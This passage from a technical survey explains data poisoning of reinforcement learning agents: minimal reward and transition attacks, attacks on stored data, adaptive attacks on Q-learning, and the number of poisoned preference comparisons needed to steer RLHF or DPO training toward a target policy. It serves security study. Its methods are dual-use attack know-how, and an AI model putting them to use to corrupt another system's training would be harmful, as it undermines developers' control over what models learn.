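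A good potential lets the agent identify the best action from the immediate reward. If Φ is set to the true state values in the chain, every step to the right gives a shaped reward of exactly 0. A bump at the left end gives −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.458 − 0.458, or about −0.146, so the agent can learn that bumping is a mistake without reaching the goal. The same amount, 0.146, is the extra reward per bump at which the agent rewarded for bumping becomes indifferent between bumping and going right.

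Potential-based shaping cannot force a new policy, because it cannot make a worse policy outscore a better one. But successful attacks are never unique, because adding a potential-based term to a poisoned reward function can make it look quite different while still forcing the same policy. The term shifts every policy's score by the same constant, so the target policy keeps the same margin.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) adds requirements for a helpful teacher. The designed rewards should keep the agent's optimal behaviour in line with the original task, be simple enough for a person to understand, and speed up learning. In one version, the teacher designs the rewards once. In another, the teacher watches the learner's current policy and adjusts the rewards as it improves, much as an adaptive attacker does. The optimisation problem differs from poisoning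 because the teacher tries to make the rewards as informative as possible rather than find the smallest change, but both teacher and attacker choose rewards according to the policy they will produce.

### How fast a teacher can train Q-learning

Teachers often care more about time than about the size of the rewards. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2020) calculates how many steps a teacher needs to make the agent's policy match a target policy. The teacher sees the agent's Q table, knows its algorithm and can give rewards of any size. The target need not be optimal under the original rewards, so the results apply unchanged to attackers.

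Their measure, the teaching dimension, is the expected number of steps the best teaching strategy needs in the hardest case. It depends on how much the teacher controls. In the table, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in an episode, after which the agent starts again, and η is the exploration rate. D is the number of steps on the shortest route to the state that is hardest to reach, and p is the smallest non-zero transition probability.

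| What the teacher controls | Steps needed in the hardest case |
|---|---|
| State, action, reward and next state | S |
| State, reward and next state | S(A − 1) |
| Reward, and the choice among next states that the environment allows | At most in proportion to SAH · (1/(1 − η))^D |
| Reward only | At most in proportion to SAH · (1/((1 − η)p))^D |

A teacher who controls everything needs one step per state. It puts the agent in the state, makes it take the target action and gives a reward large enough to give that action the highest value in the agent's table. With ten states and four actions, this takes 10 steps. If the agent chooses its own actions, it takes 30 steps in the worst case, where the target action starts with the lowest value in every state. An agent that never explores will then try each of the other three actions first, and the teacher has to punish each one. Exploration doesn't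 help on average in this worst case, because the agent is as likely to waste a step on an action it has already been punished for as to try the target action early.

The difficulty grows when the teacher cannot place the agent in a chosen state. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the "peacock", an environment with a long neck of states that leads to a fan of tail states. At each neck state, only one action can lead onwards, and any other sends the agent to a dead end until the episode ends. The teacher needs several visits to each tail state, and every visit requires the agent to get through the whole neck without exploring. With a neck of five states, reaching the tail takes about 1.7 times as long at an exploration rate of 0.1 as it does without exploration, and 32 times as long at a rate of 0.5.

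A teacher who controls only rewards also has to wait for unlikely transitions to happen by chance. If the smallest transition probability is 0.1, needing five such transitions in a row multiplies the bound by 100,000. A white-box reward poisoner has the same problem, so an environment whose important states are hard to reach can slow down even an attacker with unlimited control over rewards. However, the bound describes the worst-case environment, and many targets depend on states that the agent visits all the time, which don't have this protection.

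These results assume that training ends as soon as the agent has the target policy, and they do not penalize large rewards. An attacker who has to stay unnoticed, or keep a learner on the target policy for months, needs a different calculation.

### Teaching through human preferences

In many recent systems the learner receives comparisons instead of numerical rewards. A person looks at two responses and says which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the developer first fits a reward function to these comparisons, assuming that a person prefers the first response with probability

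1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards of the two responses. The developer then trains a policy to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, such as the model before this stage of training. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward function and adjusts the policy directly to fit the comparisons.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* studies how many comparisons someone must add to make such a learner adopt a target policy. For RLHF without the penalty, this reduces to the familiar problem of producing a reward function under which the target beats each of its neighbours by a margin. The proof then uses an earlier machine-teaching result on logistic regression, the standard statistical tool for yes-or-no outcomes. This is good evidence that the equivalence is more than a change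 of labels, since a theorem about teaching supplied the method for an attack.

If the attacker supplies all the data, an upper bound on the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and to the square of the margin. If the attacker adds to an existing dataset, the bound also grows with the size of that dataset. The method adds the same comparison repeatedly, so a filter for duplicates would catch it. It also assumes that the attacker can find two responses that differ in exactly the required way, which may be difficult with real text.

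RLHF's penalty for moving away from a reference policy changes which policies a teacher can force. With ordinary rewards, no one can make an agent strictly prefer to play rock, paper and scissors at random, but with the penalty, a random policy can be the only optimal one. Suppose the reference policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and the penalty has a weight of 1. If paper and scissors each give 0.69 more reward than rock, the best policy is to play all three equally often.

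For DPO, the number of comparisons an attacker needs depends on the distance d between the parameters of the target policy and those of the reference policy. When the attacker supplies all the data and must match the target almost exactly, the number is roughly 3.6 · k · d², where k is the strength of a separate penalty on changing the parameters. The paper concludes that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to RLHF, as the target moves further from the reference policy.

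That conclusion is weaker when the attacker only adds to existing data. The lower bound for DPO subtracts the number of comparisons already in the dataset. With k = 1 and a distance of 10, the bound falls to zero once the dataset holds about 360 comparisons, and it then gives no information about how hard the attack is. The paper argues that targets usually lie far enough from the reference policy for the bound to be useful, but this depends on the model and the dataset.

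### Where the equivalence stops

Teachers and attackers can use the same proofs about which changes force a learner to adopt a policy, how small those changes can be and how quickly they work, as long as both have the same knowledge, can make the same changes and measure the amount of change in the same way. A company that wants to know how many comparisons it needs to correct a model's behaviour can use the same formula as someone who wants to corrupt it.

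Statements about benefit and consent do not transfer between teaching and attack, because they depend on whether the rewards are real, whether the original rewards described the task correctly, and whether the agent's owner agreed to the change. None of these facts appears in the rewards and transitions that the learner receives, so a standard learning algorithm cannot use them to distinguish a teacher from an attacker.

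## Computing an attack on a known finite environment

An attacker who knows every reward and transition in a finite environment can calculate a change that forces the agent to adopt the target policy. The simplest case is a non-target-only attack on rewards, for which a one-line formula gives the smallest change that succeeds. "Non-target-only" means that the attacker changes rewards or transitions only for actions that the target policy would not take.

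### Lowering the rewards of unwanted actions

The formula follows from the identity behind the neighbour lemma. With V and Q calculated under the target policy, and μ as the share of time that the neighbour π†{s; a} spends in s,

ρ(π†) − ρ(π†{s; a}) = μ · [V(s) − Q(s, a)].

Suppose the attacker lowers the reward for taking a in s by Δ. The target policy never takes that action, so its score and its state values V stay the same. The transitions stay the same too, and so does μ. Only Q(s, a) changes. It falls by exactly Δ, because it counts the reward for a once and then the value of following the target. The neighbour now trails the target by μ · [V(s) − Q(s, a) + Δ], which has to be at least ε. The smallest reduction that achieves this is

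Δ(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − V(s) + ε/μ]⁺.

The term Q − V cancels any advantage of the unwanted action, and ε/μ adds the margin. If the target already leads by enough, the result is negative, and the superscript plus sign sets it to zero.

Each of these rewards affects the comparison with just one neighbour, so the attacker faces no trade-offs. In their paper on black-box attacks, Rakhsha and colleagues point out that every successful attack of this kind lowers each unwanted reward by at least Δ(s, a). The same attack therefore minimises the largest change, the sum of the changes and any other norm of the changes. It always exists because μ is positive, which makes Δ finite.

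To use the formula, the attacker

1. solves a set of linear equations for the target policy's score and its state values V;
2. calculates Q(s, a) for every other action from the Bellman equation;
3. works out how much time each neighbour spends in the state where it deviates;
4. subtracts Δ(s, a) from each unwanted action's reward.

With discounting, the formula is exact for the score ρ, which includes the factor (1 − γ). If the attacker measures the margin in the discounted total instead, the last term becomes (1 − γ)ε/μ. The black-box paper defines the score as the discounted total but gives the last term as ε/μ. An attack that uses its formula still succeeds, but at γ = 0.99 the margin term is a hundred times larger than necessary.

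### A two-state example

Suppose an environment has two states, and in each the agent can try to stay or switch to the other. Either action succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. The reward is 0 for each step in state 1 and 1 for each step in state 2, whatever the agent does. There is no discounting, so a policy's score is its average reward per step. The best policy is to switch in state 1 and stay in state 2, which keeps the agent in state 2 for 90% of the time and scores 0.9. The attacker wants the agent to do the reverse, staying in state 1 and switching in state 2, with a margin of 0.1.

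Under this target policy, the agent's next state is state 1 with probability 0.9 wherever it is now, so the target scores 0.1. The two states have the same prospects after one step and differ only in their immediate reward, which gives V(1) = −0.1 and V(2) = 0.9. In the average-reward case, Q subtracts the score from each reward, so switching once in state 1 has a value of

Q(1, switch) = 0 − 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.7.

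This exceeds V(1) by 0.8. Staying once in state 2 has a value of 1.7, which also exceeds V(2) by 0.8. One neighbour always switches and the other always stays, and both spend half their time in each state. So μ is 0.5, and the formula gives

Δ = 0.8 + 0.1/0.5 = 1.0

for both unwanted actions. The attacker lowers the reward for switching in state 1 from 0 to −1, and the reward for staying in state 2 from 1 to 0.

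The policy of always switching now earns −1 half the time and 1 the other half, so it scores 0. The policy of always staying earns nothing in either state, so it also scores 0. The target still scores 0.1 and beats both by exactly the margin. The original best policy now scores −0.1. A victim that plans with these rewards adopts the target, and its true average reward falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

### Changing the target's rewards as well

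An attacker who may also raise the rewards of the target actions can succeed with smaller changes. As long as the transitions stay the same, every policy's visit shares are known and its score is linear in the rewards. Standard software can then find the smallest successful change by solving a convex problem with one linear condition per neighbour.

In the example, the attacker can halve the largest change by raising both target rewards by 0.5 and lowering the other two by 0.5. The target then scores 0.6 and both neighbours score 0.5. To minimise the sum of the changes, the attacker should instead raise the reward for staying in state 1 by about 0.56 and lower the reward for staying in state 2 by the same amount. The changes then add up to 1.11, compared with 2 for either of the other attacks. So the choice of norm matters again once the attacker can change the target's rewards.

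In the conference version of their work, Rakhsha and colleagues give bounds on the cost of a reward attack that an attacker can calculate without solving the optimisation problem. For average reward, they are

(κ/2) · (the largest Δ(s, a)) ≤ cost ≤ the norm of all the Δ(s, a).

The upper bound is the largest reward change that the non-target-only attack makes. In the lower bound, κ measures how much the effects of different actions overlap. The overlap between two state-action pairs is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of their two probabilities of reaching that state, and κ is the smallest overlap between any two state-action pairs. In the example, κ is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the minimum for the largest reward change must lie between 0.1 and 1.0, and its true value is 0.5.

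The factor κ appears because changes in reward accumulate over time. Even if no reward changes by more than c, the gap between two Q values can shift by as much as 2c/κ. When κ is low, two actions can put the agent on different paths for a long time, and many small changes along those paths add up. In a deterministic environment where two actions lead to different states, κ is zero, so the lower bound is also zero. Discounting avoids this by replacing κ with 1 − γ + γκ, which stays positive.

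### Changing where actions lead

Some attackers can alter transitions but not rewards. Since Q(s, a) includes the expected value of the next state, such an attacker can lower Q(s, a) for an unwanted action by making that action lead to lower-value states. The non-target-only attack in the conference paper uses the state with the lowest V as a sink and redirects unwanted actions towards it.

In the two-state example, this hardly works. Even if trying to stay in state 2 always sent the agent to state 1, the worst place to send it, the neighbour that always stays would still slip back into state 2 for one step in eleven and score 0.091. The target scores 0.1, so the margin is only about 0.009. It is this small because the target policy goes to state 1 nine times out of ten, and going there every time is barely worse.

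Rakhsha and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for such an attack to exist. Leaving aside a small correction for how far probabilities may fall, it requires

R(s, π†(s)) − R(s, a) + (the expected V of the next state under the target) − (the lowest V) ≥ ε · (1 + τ_max)

for every unwanted action that does not already trail by the margin. Here τ_max is the longest average time the target policy takes to get from one state to another. In the example, the left side is 0.1 for both unwanted actions, and τ_max is 10 because the target needs ten steps on average to get from state 1 to state 2. The condition therefore holds for margins up to 0.1/11, or about 0.009. That is exactly the largest margin available, although in general the condition is only sufficient.

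If all rewards are equal, no transition attack can work, even one that also changes the transitions for the target actions. Every policy's score is an average of rewards, so if all rewards are within less than ε of each other, no policy can outscore another by ε.

In the example, changing the target's transitions makes a large difference to the margin. Suppose the attacker swaps the effects of the two actions, so that "stay" usually moves the agent and "switch" usually keeps it in place. The target policy now keeps the agent in state 2 90% of the time and scores 0.9, while both neighbours score 0.5, so the margin is 0.4. If the attacker instead makes every action succeed only 40% of the time, a milder change, the target scores 0.6 and the neighbours 0.5, which is enough for a margin of 0.1.

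Whether the swap harms the victim depends on what the attacker changed. If the attacker changed the environment itself, an agent that adopts the target earns 0.9 per step, as much as before the attack. If the attacker only falsified the description given to a planner, the agent acts in the original environment and earns 0.1. For agents that learn online, Rakhsha and colleagues model real, "physical" changes to the next state. They leave attacks on the agent's perception to later work because false observations would have to stay consistent with how the environment behaves.

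The attacker must also choose δ, the fraction of its original probability that every transition must keep. A small δ allows more drastic changes but can create states that the agent takes a very long time to leave. The average reward over a realistic run may then be far from the long-run score the attacker calculated, so Rakhsha and colleagues advise taking the length of the run into account when choosing δ.

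### Changing rewards and transitions together

An attacker who can change both rewards and transitions has more options but a harder problem. Changing the transitions also changes the visit shares, and a policy's score is computed by multiplying those shares by the rewards, which the attacker is also choosing. These products of unknowns make the problem non-convex, so the average of two successful attacks can fail, and a solver that keeps improving its answer may not reach the best one.

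The two-state example shows how averaging can fail. One attack swaps the rewards of the states, so that state 1 pays 1 and state 2 pays 0. The target then scores 0.9 and its neighbours 0.5. Another attack swaps the effects of the actions and gives the same scores, so each attack has a margin of 0.4. Averaging the two attacks makes every reward 0.5 and every action equally likely to lead to either state. All policies then score 0.5, so the margin is zero.

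Leaving the target actions alone removes the difficulty. The target's score, visit shares and state values are then constants that the attacker can calculate in advance. By the identity at the start of this section, the target beats a neighbour by ε if

V(s) − Q(s, a) ≥ ε/μ.

The left side is linear in the reward and transition probabilities of the pair (s, a). The right side still contains μ, which depends on those probabilities in a more complicated way. Rakhsha and colleagues deal with this by rewriting 1/μ. Under average reward, 1/μ is the average number of steps between the neighbour's visits to s. After deviating in s, the neighbour takes one step to some next state s′ and then follows the target until it returns. So

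1/μ = 1 + Σ P(s, a, s′) · τ(s′, s), with the sum over all next states s′,

where τ(s′, s) is the average time the target policy takes to get from s′ to s, or zero if they are the same state. These travel times are constants too, so the whole condition is linear in what the attacker can change. A similar formula works with discounting.

Each condition and each term in the cost now involves a single state-action pair, so the problem splits into |S|(|A| − 1) small convex problems that the attacker can solve separately. The two-state example has two of them. Suppose the attacker weights changes in reward by 3 and changes in probability by 1, as in the simulations below.

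The first problem concerns the action "switch" in state 1. Let q be the probability that it reaches state 2, originally 0.9, and let r be the reduction in its reward. The condition simplifies to r ≥ 1.11q. With the original transitions, r must be 1 and the cost is 3. If the attacker instead reduces q almost to zero, so that "switch" no longer does anything in state 1, the reward barely has to change and the cost is 1.8.

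The second problem concerns staying in state 2, where the condition is r ≥ 1 whatever the transitions are. Sending the agent to state 1 more often lowers Q, but it also makes the agent return to state 2 less often. The neighbour then deviates less often, so each deviation has to lose more. At a margin of 0.1, the two effects cancel exactly. The attacker should leave these transitions unchanged and lower the reward by 1, at a cost of 3.

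The table compares attacks on the example that reach a margin of 0.1. The cost is that of the most heavily changed state-action pair.

| What the attacker may change | Successful attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Non-target rewards | Lower both by 1 | 3.0 |
| All rewards | Raise the target's by 0.5 and lower the others by 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Non-target transitions | None | – |
| All transitions | Make every action succeed 40% of the time | 1.0 |
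| Non-target rewards and transitions | Disable "switch" in state 1 and lower the reward for staying in state 2 by 1 | 3.0 |

For the unrestricted problem, Rakhsha and colleagues solve the convex version from different starting points and keep the attack that changes the original environment least. For transition-only attacks, the starting points are many altered environments in which the target policy's own transitions are more favourable to it. For joint attacks, they are mixtures of the original environment with the reward-only and transition-only attacks already found. This search can miss the best attack, so the smallest change it finds is only an upper limit on the true minimum.

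### Bounds on the cost of a joint attack

Rakhsha and colleagues also prove bounds for the joint problem. Any successful attack costs at least

(1 − γ + γδκ) / (2/C_r + γ · span/C_p) · (the largest [Q(s, a) − V(s)]⁺),

where span is the difference between the highest and lowest V, and C_r and C_p are the weights on changes in reward and probability. The bound rises with the advantage of the unwanted actions and with the price of making changes. It falls when the span is large, because redirecting the agent then has more effect.

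The upper bound comes from a specific non-target-only attack. Each unit of attack cost lowers Q by 1/C_r if used to reduce the reward, and by γ · (V(s′) − the lowest V)/(2C_p) if used to move probability from state s′ to the state with the lowest V. The attack first moves probability away from the most valuable states, as long as this lowers Q more per unit of cost than reducing the reward and does not lower Q more than necessary. It then reduces the reward to lower Q by the remaining amount.

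In the two-state example, a unit of cost lowers Q by 1/2 by changing transitions and by 1/3 by changing rewards, so this attack redirects the agent first. But the comparison ignores the effect on how often the agent returns. When the action is staying in state 2, the redirection doesn't help, and the attacker still has to lower the reward by 1. The total cost is 4.8, whereas changing the reward alone would cost 3.0. The upper bound is therefore valid but can be well above the cost of a simpler attack.

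### Simulations on small environments

Rakhsha and colleagues tested these attacks on two small environments. The first is a chain of four states in which the agent can go left or right. The chosen move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent lands in a random state. The reward is 0.5 in two states and −0.5 in a third, and the researchers varied it between −5 and 5 in the fourth. The target policy is to go right in every state. The second environment is a navigation task with nine states and two actions in each. The reward is −2.5 in three states, 1 in two and 0 in three, and the researchers again varied it in the last.

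The researchers measured an attack's cost by its change to the most heavily changed state-action pair. They set δ to 0.0001 and the discount factor to 0.99. In one set of tests, they fixed the varying reward at −2.5 and raised the margin from 0 to 1. Every attack that could change rewards succeeded at every margin tested, with cost rising as the margin increased. On the chain, the attack that could change only transitions failed once the margin exceeded 0.75.

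The earlier conference paper by Rakhsha and colleagues used the same chain with average reward and reported a limit of 0.85. Both numbers are the margins at which the heuristic search for transition attacks stopped finding a solution, so a better search might find attacks at higher margins. Some limit must exist, however, because no policy can outperform another by more than the gap between the highest and lowest rewards.

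In both environments, the joint attack could have a much lower cost than changing only rewards or only transitions. Its cost was also much lower than that of the joint attack restricted to non-target actions. The two-state example has the same pattern, with a cost of 3.0 for the restricted attack and at most 1.0 for the unrestricted one. Against a planner, the restriction substantially raises the cost, and its only benefit is easier computation. The restriction is worthwhile against agents that keep learning.

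The chain also allows a check on the bounds. With a margin of 0.1 and the fourth state's reward at −2.5, the results were:

| Discount | Lower bound | Cost of the attack found | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average reward) | 0.006 | 0.823 | 13.730 |
| 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.831 | 9.851 |

A cost of 0.823 is small. At a weight of 3, it would be equivalent to changing each reward by at most 0.27, in an environment where rewards range from −2.5 to 0.5. But the attacker could not have learned this from the bounds, because under average reward the upper bound is more than 2,000 times the lower one.

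The lower bound may be even weaker. Without discounting, it is proportional to δ, and at the stated δ of 0.0001 it cannot exceed 0.0001 in this chain. The published value of 0.006 presumably assumes a larger δ. An attacker who wants to know an attack's cost has to solve the optimisation problem, which takes far longer for joint attacks than for the convex versions.

### Attacks on stored data

Many agents never receive a description of their environment and instead estimate one from stored records, each containing a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Ma and colleagues study a victim of this kind, called a certainty-equivalence learner. It estimates each transition probability by counting how often each next state followed an action, and each reward by averaging the recorded rewards. It then finds the best policy for this estimated environment as though the estimates were exact.

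The attacker changes only the recorded rewards, from r⁰ to r, and solves the following problem:

minimise the norm of r − r⁰

subject to R̂(s, a) = the average of r over the records for s and a,

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ · Σ P̂(s, a, s′) · Q(s′, π†(s′)), for all s and a,

and Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε, for every a other than π†(s).

Here R̂ and P̂ are the victim's estimates. The Q values of an optimal policy normally involve a maximum over actions, which is not linear. The attacker can replace that maximum with the Q value of the target action, because the last condition guarantees that the target action is best. All the conditions are then linear, and the problem is convex.

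The attack problem has a solution whenever the records cover every state-action pair. Ma and colleagues construct one by making the average reward (1 − γ)ε for every target action and −γε for every other action. Every target action then has a Q value of ε, and every other action has a Q value of 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a margin ε of 0.1, the two rewards are 0.01 and −0.09. This works for any transitions because it erases the original rewards, but it is rarely the attack that changes the rewards least.

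Because this margin applies to Q, the non-target-only attack lowers the reward for each unwanted action by [Q(s, a) − V(s) + ε]⁺, without dividing by μ. The attacker subtracts this amount from the reward in every record of that state and action.

Changing every reward recorded for a state-action pair by the same amount is always among the smallest attacks that work. Suppose an action appears in 50 records and its average reward has to fall by 1. The attacker can lower all 50 rewards by 1 or a single reward by 50. The sizes of the changes add up to 50 either way, but the square root of the sum of their squares is about 7 for the even shift and 50 for the single edit. An attacker who minimises the plain sum can therefore concentrate the changes in a few records, which Ma and colleagues consider easier to carry out and harder to detect. This does require fewer edits, but a reward 50 below all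 the others for the same action would be easy to spot.

The bounds on the cost use a quantity that the attacker can estimate from the clean data. Let G be the largest amount, over all states, by which the best unwanted action's original Q value exceeds the target action's, plus ε. If the cost is the largest change to any record, it lies between

(1 − γ)G/2 and (1 + γ)G/2.

The upper bound comes from raising the Q value of every target action by G/2, lowering all the others by G/2, and working out which rewards produce those values. At a discount factor of 0.9, the lower and upper bounds are 0.05G and 0.95G. At 0.99 they differ by a factor of 199, so they only loosely constrain how much the attacker must change the rewards when the agent plans far ahead.

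Ma and colleagues first tried the attack on their two-state toy environment, with four records and a margin of 1. The smallest attack under the Euclidean norm swapped the rewards, so that moving gave 1 and staying gave 0. This changed the Q values from 10 for staying and 9 for moving to 9 for staying and 10 for moving.

Two further tests used grid mazes with one record for each state and action. In the first, the agent received a reward of −1 for ordinary cells, −10 for grey cells and 2 for the goal. The attacker wanted the agent to take a different route to the goal. The attack raised rewards along the new route and lowered them along the old one, mostly with larger changes near the start. The changes had a norm of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. In the second maze, the agent preferred a nearby goal with a reward of 1 to a more distant goal with a reward of 2, because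 each step had a reward of −1. Sending it to the distant goal required changes with a norm of only 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards.

The attack changed the victim's route as intended in both mazes, but the comparison with the original rewards understates the size of the reward changes. The norm of the original rewards grows with every cell in the maze, including cells unrelated to either route, so the same attack would look even smaller in a larger maze. The size of individual changes is more informative. The largest in the first maze was 2.139, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal.

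The attacker must see all the records and know how the victim makes its estimates. Ma and colleagues extend the approach to the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for continuous motion, where they solve a stricter convex problem in place of the original.

An attacker can poison transitions in stored data by editing the recorded next states. These edits are coarser than those in the theory. With ten records for an action, each edit shifts the estimated probability by 0.1, so reducing a probability of 0.9 to zero requires changing nine of them. Rakhsha and colleagues note that their attack cost also does not depend on which state replaces which. This matters when states are images, because replacing a frame with a nearly identical one is a much smaller change than replacing it with a different scene.

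## Steering an agent while it learns

An online learner never receives a description of its environment, so an attacker has to poison its experience one step at a time. The simplest method is to compute a poisoned environment in advance, as if the learner were a planner. The attacker then uses that environment to generate the response to each of the learner's actions. An efficient learner will find the target policy, and the attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses.

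### From low regret to the target policy

Rakhsha and colleagues give a bound on how often such a learner strays from the target. The bound follows from the Bellman equation. Let ρ, V and Q be the target policy's score and values in the poisoned environment, under average reward. Rearranging the equation gives the reward that the learner gives up at a single step:

ρ − R(s, a) = [V(s) − Q(s, a)] + [the expected V of the next state − V(s)]

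Summed over a long run, the second brackets cancel except for the difference between the last state's value and the first's. The learner's expected regret is therefore within 2‖V‖ of the sum of the first brackets, where ‖V‖ is the largest absolute state value.

The first bracket is zero whenever the learner takes the target action. For any other action, it is at least ε/μ, the gap in Q that a score margin of ε requires. If μ_max is the largest share of time that any neighbour spends in the state where it deviates, every off-target step adds at least ε/μ_max to the regret. A learner with low regret can't afford many of these steps:

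expected share of off-target steps ≤ (μ_max / (ε · T)) · (expected Regret(T) + 2‖V‖)

In the two-state example from the previous section, μ_max is 0.5 and the margin ε is 0.1. If the learner's regret is 1,000 after 100,000 steps, at most about 5,000 of those steps, or 5%, were off target. The term with ‖V‖ adds only nine steps to this bound. If the regret grows in proportion to the square root of T, it reaches 10,000 after 10 million steps, and the bound on the share of off-target steps falls to about 0.5%.

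For discounted problems, the learner's guarantee limits the number of steps that no near-optimal policy would take. Rakhsha and colleagues define "near-optimal" as within ε of the best score. In the poisoned environment only the target policy is that good, so this number is exactly the number of off-target steps. (Strictly, the attacker needs a margin slightly above ε, because the definition also admits a policy that trails by exactly ε.)

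The bound is only as good as the guarantee on regret. The standard example of a no-regret learner is UCRL, an algorithm that keeps a range of plausible values for every reward and transition and acts as if the most favourable ones were true, which leads it to try actions it knows little about. With probability 1 − p, its regret is at most

34 · D · |S| · √(|A| · T · log(T/p)),

where D, the diameter, is the average time needed to travel between the two states that are furthest apart, by the quickest route. Even in the two-state example, where D is only 1.1 steps, this formula doesn't guarantee a 5% share until the learner has taken billions of steps. The formula covers the worst case, so simulations are a better guide to how long an attack takes.

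### Keeping the cost from growing with time

The bound on off-target steps holds for any poisoned environment in which the target leads by the margin, but the attacker's cost depends heavily on which of these environments they choose.

An attacker who alters the rewards for target actions has to keep altering them after the learner has adopted the target policy. In the two-state toy example, raising the target rewards by 0.5 and lowering the others by 0.5 requires changes totaling 50,000 after 100,000 steps and 5 million after 10 million steps.

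With the non-target-only attack, each change is twice as large, but the attacker makes one only when the learner goes off target. With the regret assumed above, the total change is 5,000 after 100,000 steps and 50,000 after 10 million. The average change per step shrinks towards zero because it is at most the largest single change multiplied by the share of off-target steps.

A larger margin can also reduce the total change to the rewards, although it always increases the change needed to attack a planner. With a margin of 0.4 in the two-state example, the attacker has to lower each unwanted reward by 1.6 instead of 1.0. But each off-target step now adds 0.8 to the learner's regret instead of 0.2, so a regret of 1,000 allows only 1,250 such steps, and the changes add up to 2,000 instead of 5,000. The reduction is smaller if the regret also rises, which is likely because the learner now faces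 a wider range of rewards.

Altering transitions can also slow the learner down. If the attack makes some state very hard to reach or leave, the diameter grows, and UCRL's regret bound grows in proportion. Rakhsha and colleagues give this as a further reason to match δ to the length of training.

### Tests on UCRL and Q-learning

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the method on the four-state chain and the nine-state navigation task from their planning experiments, with a margin of 0.1 and 20 runs of each setting. The victims were UCRL, learning from average rewards, and Q-learning, with a discount of 0.99 and an exploration rate of 0.001. For each victim, they compared the non-target-only attack on rewards and transitions, its unrestricted version, and no attack. The attacker knew the original environment but did not use the victim's algorithm.

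The non-target-only attack made both victims adopt the target policy at a low cost. The unrestricted attack had a much lower cost against a planner, but against these learners its total cost grew in proportion to time. The earlier conference version found the same pattern when the attacker changed only rewards or only transitions, with UCRL as the victim.

The share of off-target steps and the average cost both kept falling when the victim used UCRL, but levelled off when it used Q-learning, because the Q-learning agent never stops exploring. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.001, random choices alone should cause about one off-target step in 2,000.

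### Why a fixed attack can be slow

These attacks are non-adaptive, meaning that the change to a reward depends on the state and the action and stays the same throughout training. An adaptive attack also depends on what the agent has learned so far. Zhang and colleagues show that adaptive attacks can be far faster when the victim is a Q-learner that explores only by taking random actions.

In the five-state chain example, the target policy is to bump into the wall at the left end and go right everywhere else. The agent starts next to the goal. A fixed attack soon teaches it to go right there, but this takes it away from the left end, where it has to learn to bump into the wall. From then on, it reaches the left end only by making several random moves to the left. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, it moves left 5% of the time.

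From the starting state, the agent needs 1/0.05 = 20 steps on average to move one state left. From the next state, it usually steps back to the right and has to get back to where it was, so moving one state further left than before takes an average of 20 + 19 × 20 = 400 steps. The state after that takes 20 + 19 × 400 = 7,620. Reaching the left end for the first time therefore takes about 8,040 steps on average. With one more state in the chain, it would take about 153,000, and each further state multiplies the time by roughly 19.

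This agrees well with the measured result. Zhang and colleagues capped each reward change at 0.2, twice the penalty for an ordinary move, and used a fixed attack that raises the Q values of target actions and lowers the others as far as the cap allows. Over 1,000 runs of 100,000 steps each, the agent's Q table differed from the target for 9,430 steps on average. On chains of 3 to 12 states, with a much higher cap of 2, the best fixed attack they found still took a time that grew roughly exponentially with the number of states.

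The exponential growth depends on how the victim explores. UCRL seeks out states it knows little about, and its regret bound rises with the number of states and the diameter, neither of which grows exponentially in this chain. The growth also depends on the measure, since Zhang and colleagues count errors even in states that the agent never enters. During most of those 9,430 steps, the agent was probably going right, as the attacker wanted, and the table was wrong only at the left end. For an attacker who cares about the agent's behaviour, the fixed attack is faster than that number suggests.

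### The Fast Adaptive Attack

The adaptive attack that Zhang and colleagues designed takes the agent to the difficult states on purpose. The attacker reads the agent's Q table at every step and uses rewards to lead it to one target state at a time, where a target state is one in which the attacker cares what the agent does. The attack works as follows:

1. Rank the target states by their distance from the starting state, with the farthest first.
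2. Compute the quickest route to the first target state in the ranking where the agent's preferred action is still wrong.
3. Adjust the rewards so that the agent follows this route, except in target states it has already learned, where it should keep taking the target action.
4. When the agent arrives, adjust the rewards until its table ranks the target action first.
5. Repeat for the next state in the ranking until the whole table is correct.

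To make the agent prefer a target action, the attacker calculates how the next update would change the table without interference, then changes the reward just enough to produce the desired ranking. If the agent took the target action, the update must put that action's entry above all the others; otherwise, it must put the entry for the action taken below the target's.

In the earlier chain example, with a learning rate of 0.5, the correct entries at the left end are 0.458 for "right" and 0.312 for "left". When the agent steps right, the attacker lowers the reward by 0.312, which brings the entry for "right" down to 0.302. The agent now prefers to bump into the wall. A bump would normally reduce the entry for "left" to 0.247, so the attacker adds 0.131 to the reward to keep it at 0.312.

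The attacker has to add the same 0.131 to the reward after every bump. This kind of attack changes the rewards for target actions, so the total change to the rewards can grow with time, as it does in the unrestricted attack. Zhang and colleagues don't count this total.

The ranking prevents early lessons from keeping the agent out of states where the attacker still has to teach it. If the attacker first taught the agent to go right in the second state from the left, the agent would turn back there and could reach the left end only by a random move, or not at all if it never explored. Starting with the farthest state avoids this, because that state is not on the quickest route to any nearer one.

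#### The conditions for a fast attack

The number of steps at which the table is wrong is at most

k · |S| · |A| · H/(1 − η) + (|A|/(1 − η)) · (|A|/η)ᵏ · D,

where k is the number of target states, H is the maximum length of an episode and η is the exploration rate. D is again the time needed to travel between the two most distant states, this time for an agent that sometimes explores at random.

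The bound is exponential in k because the agent may have already learned a target action that points away from its next destination, and it then needs a random move to get past that state. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, each extra target state multiplies the second term by 20. The attack is therefore guaranteed to be fast only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of |S|. On a grid, where travel times grow at most with the square of the number of states, the total is then polynomial in |S|.

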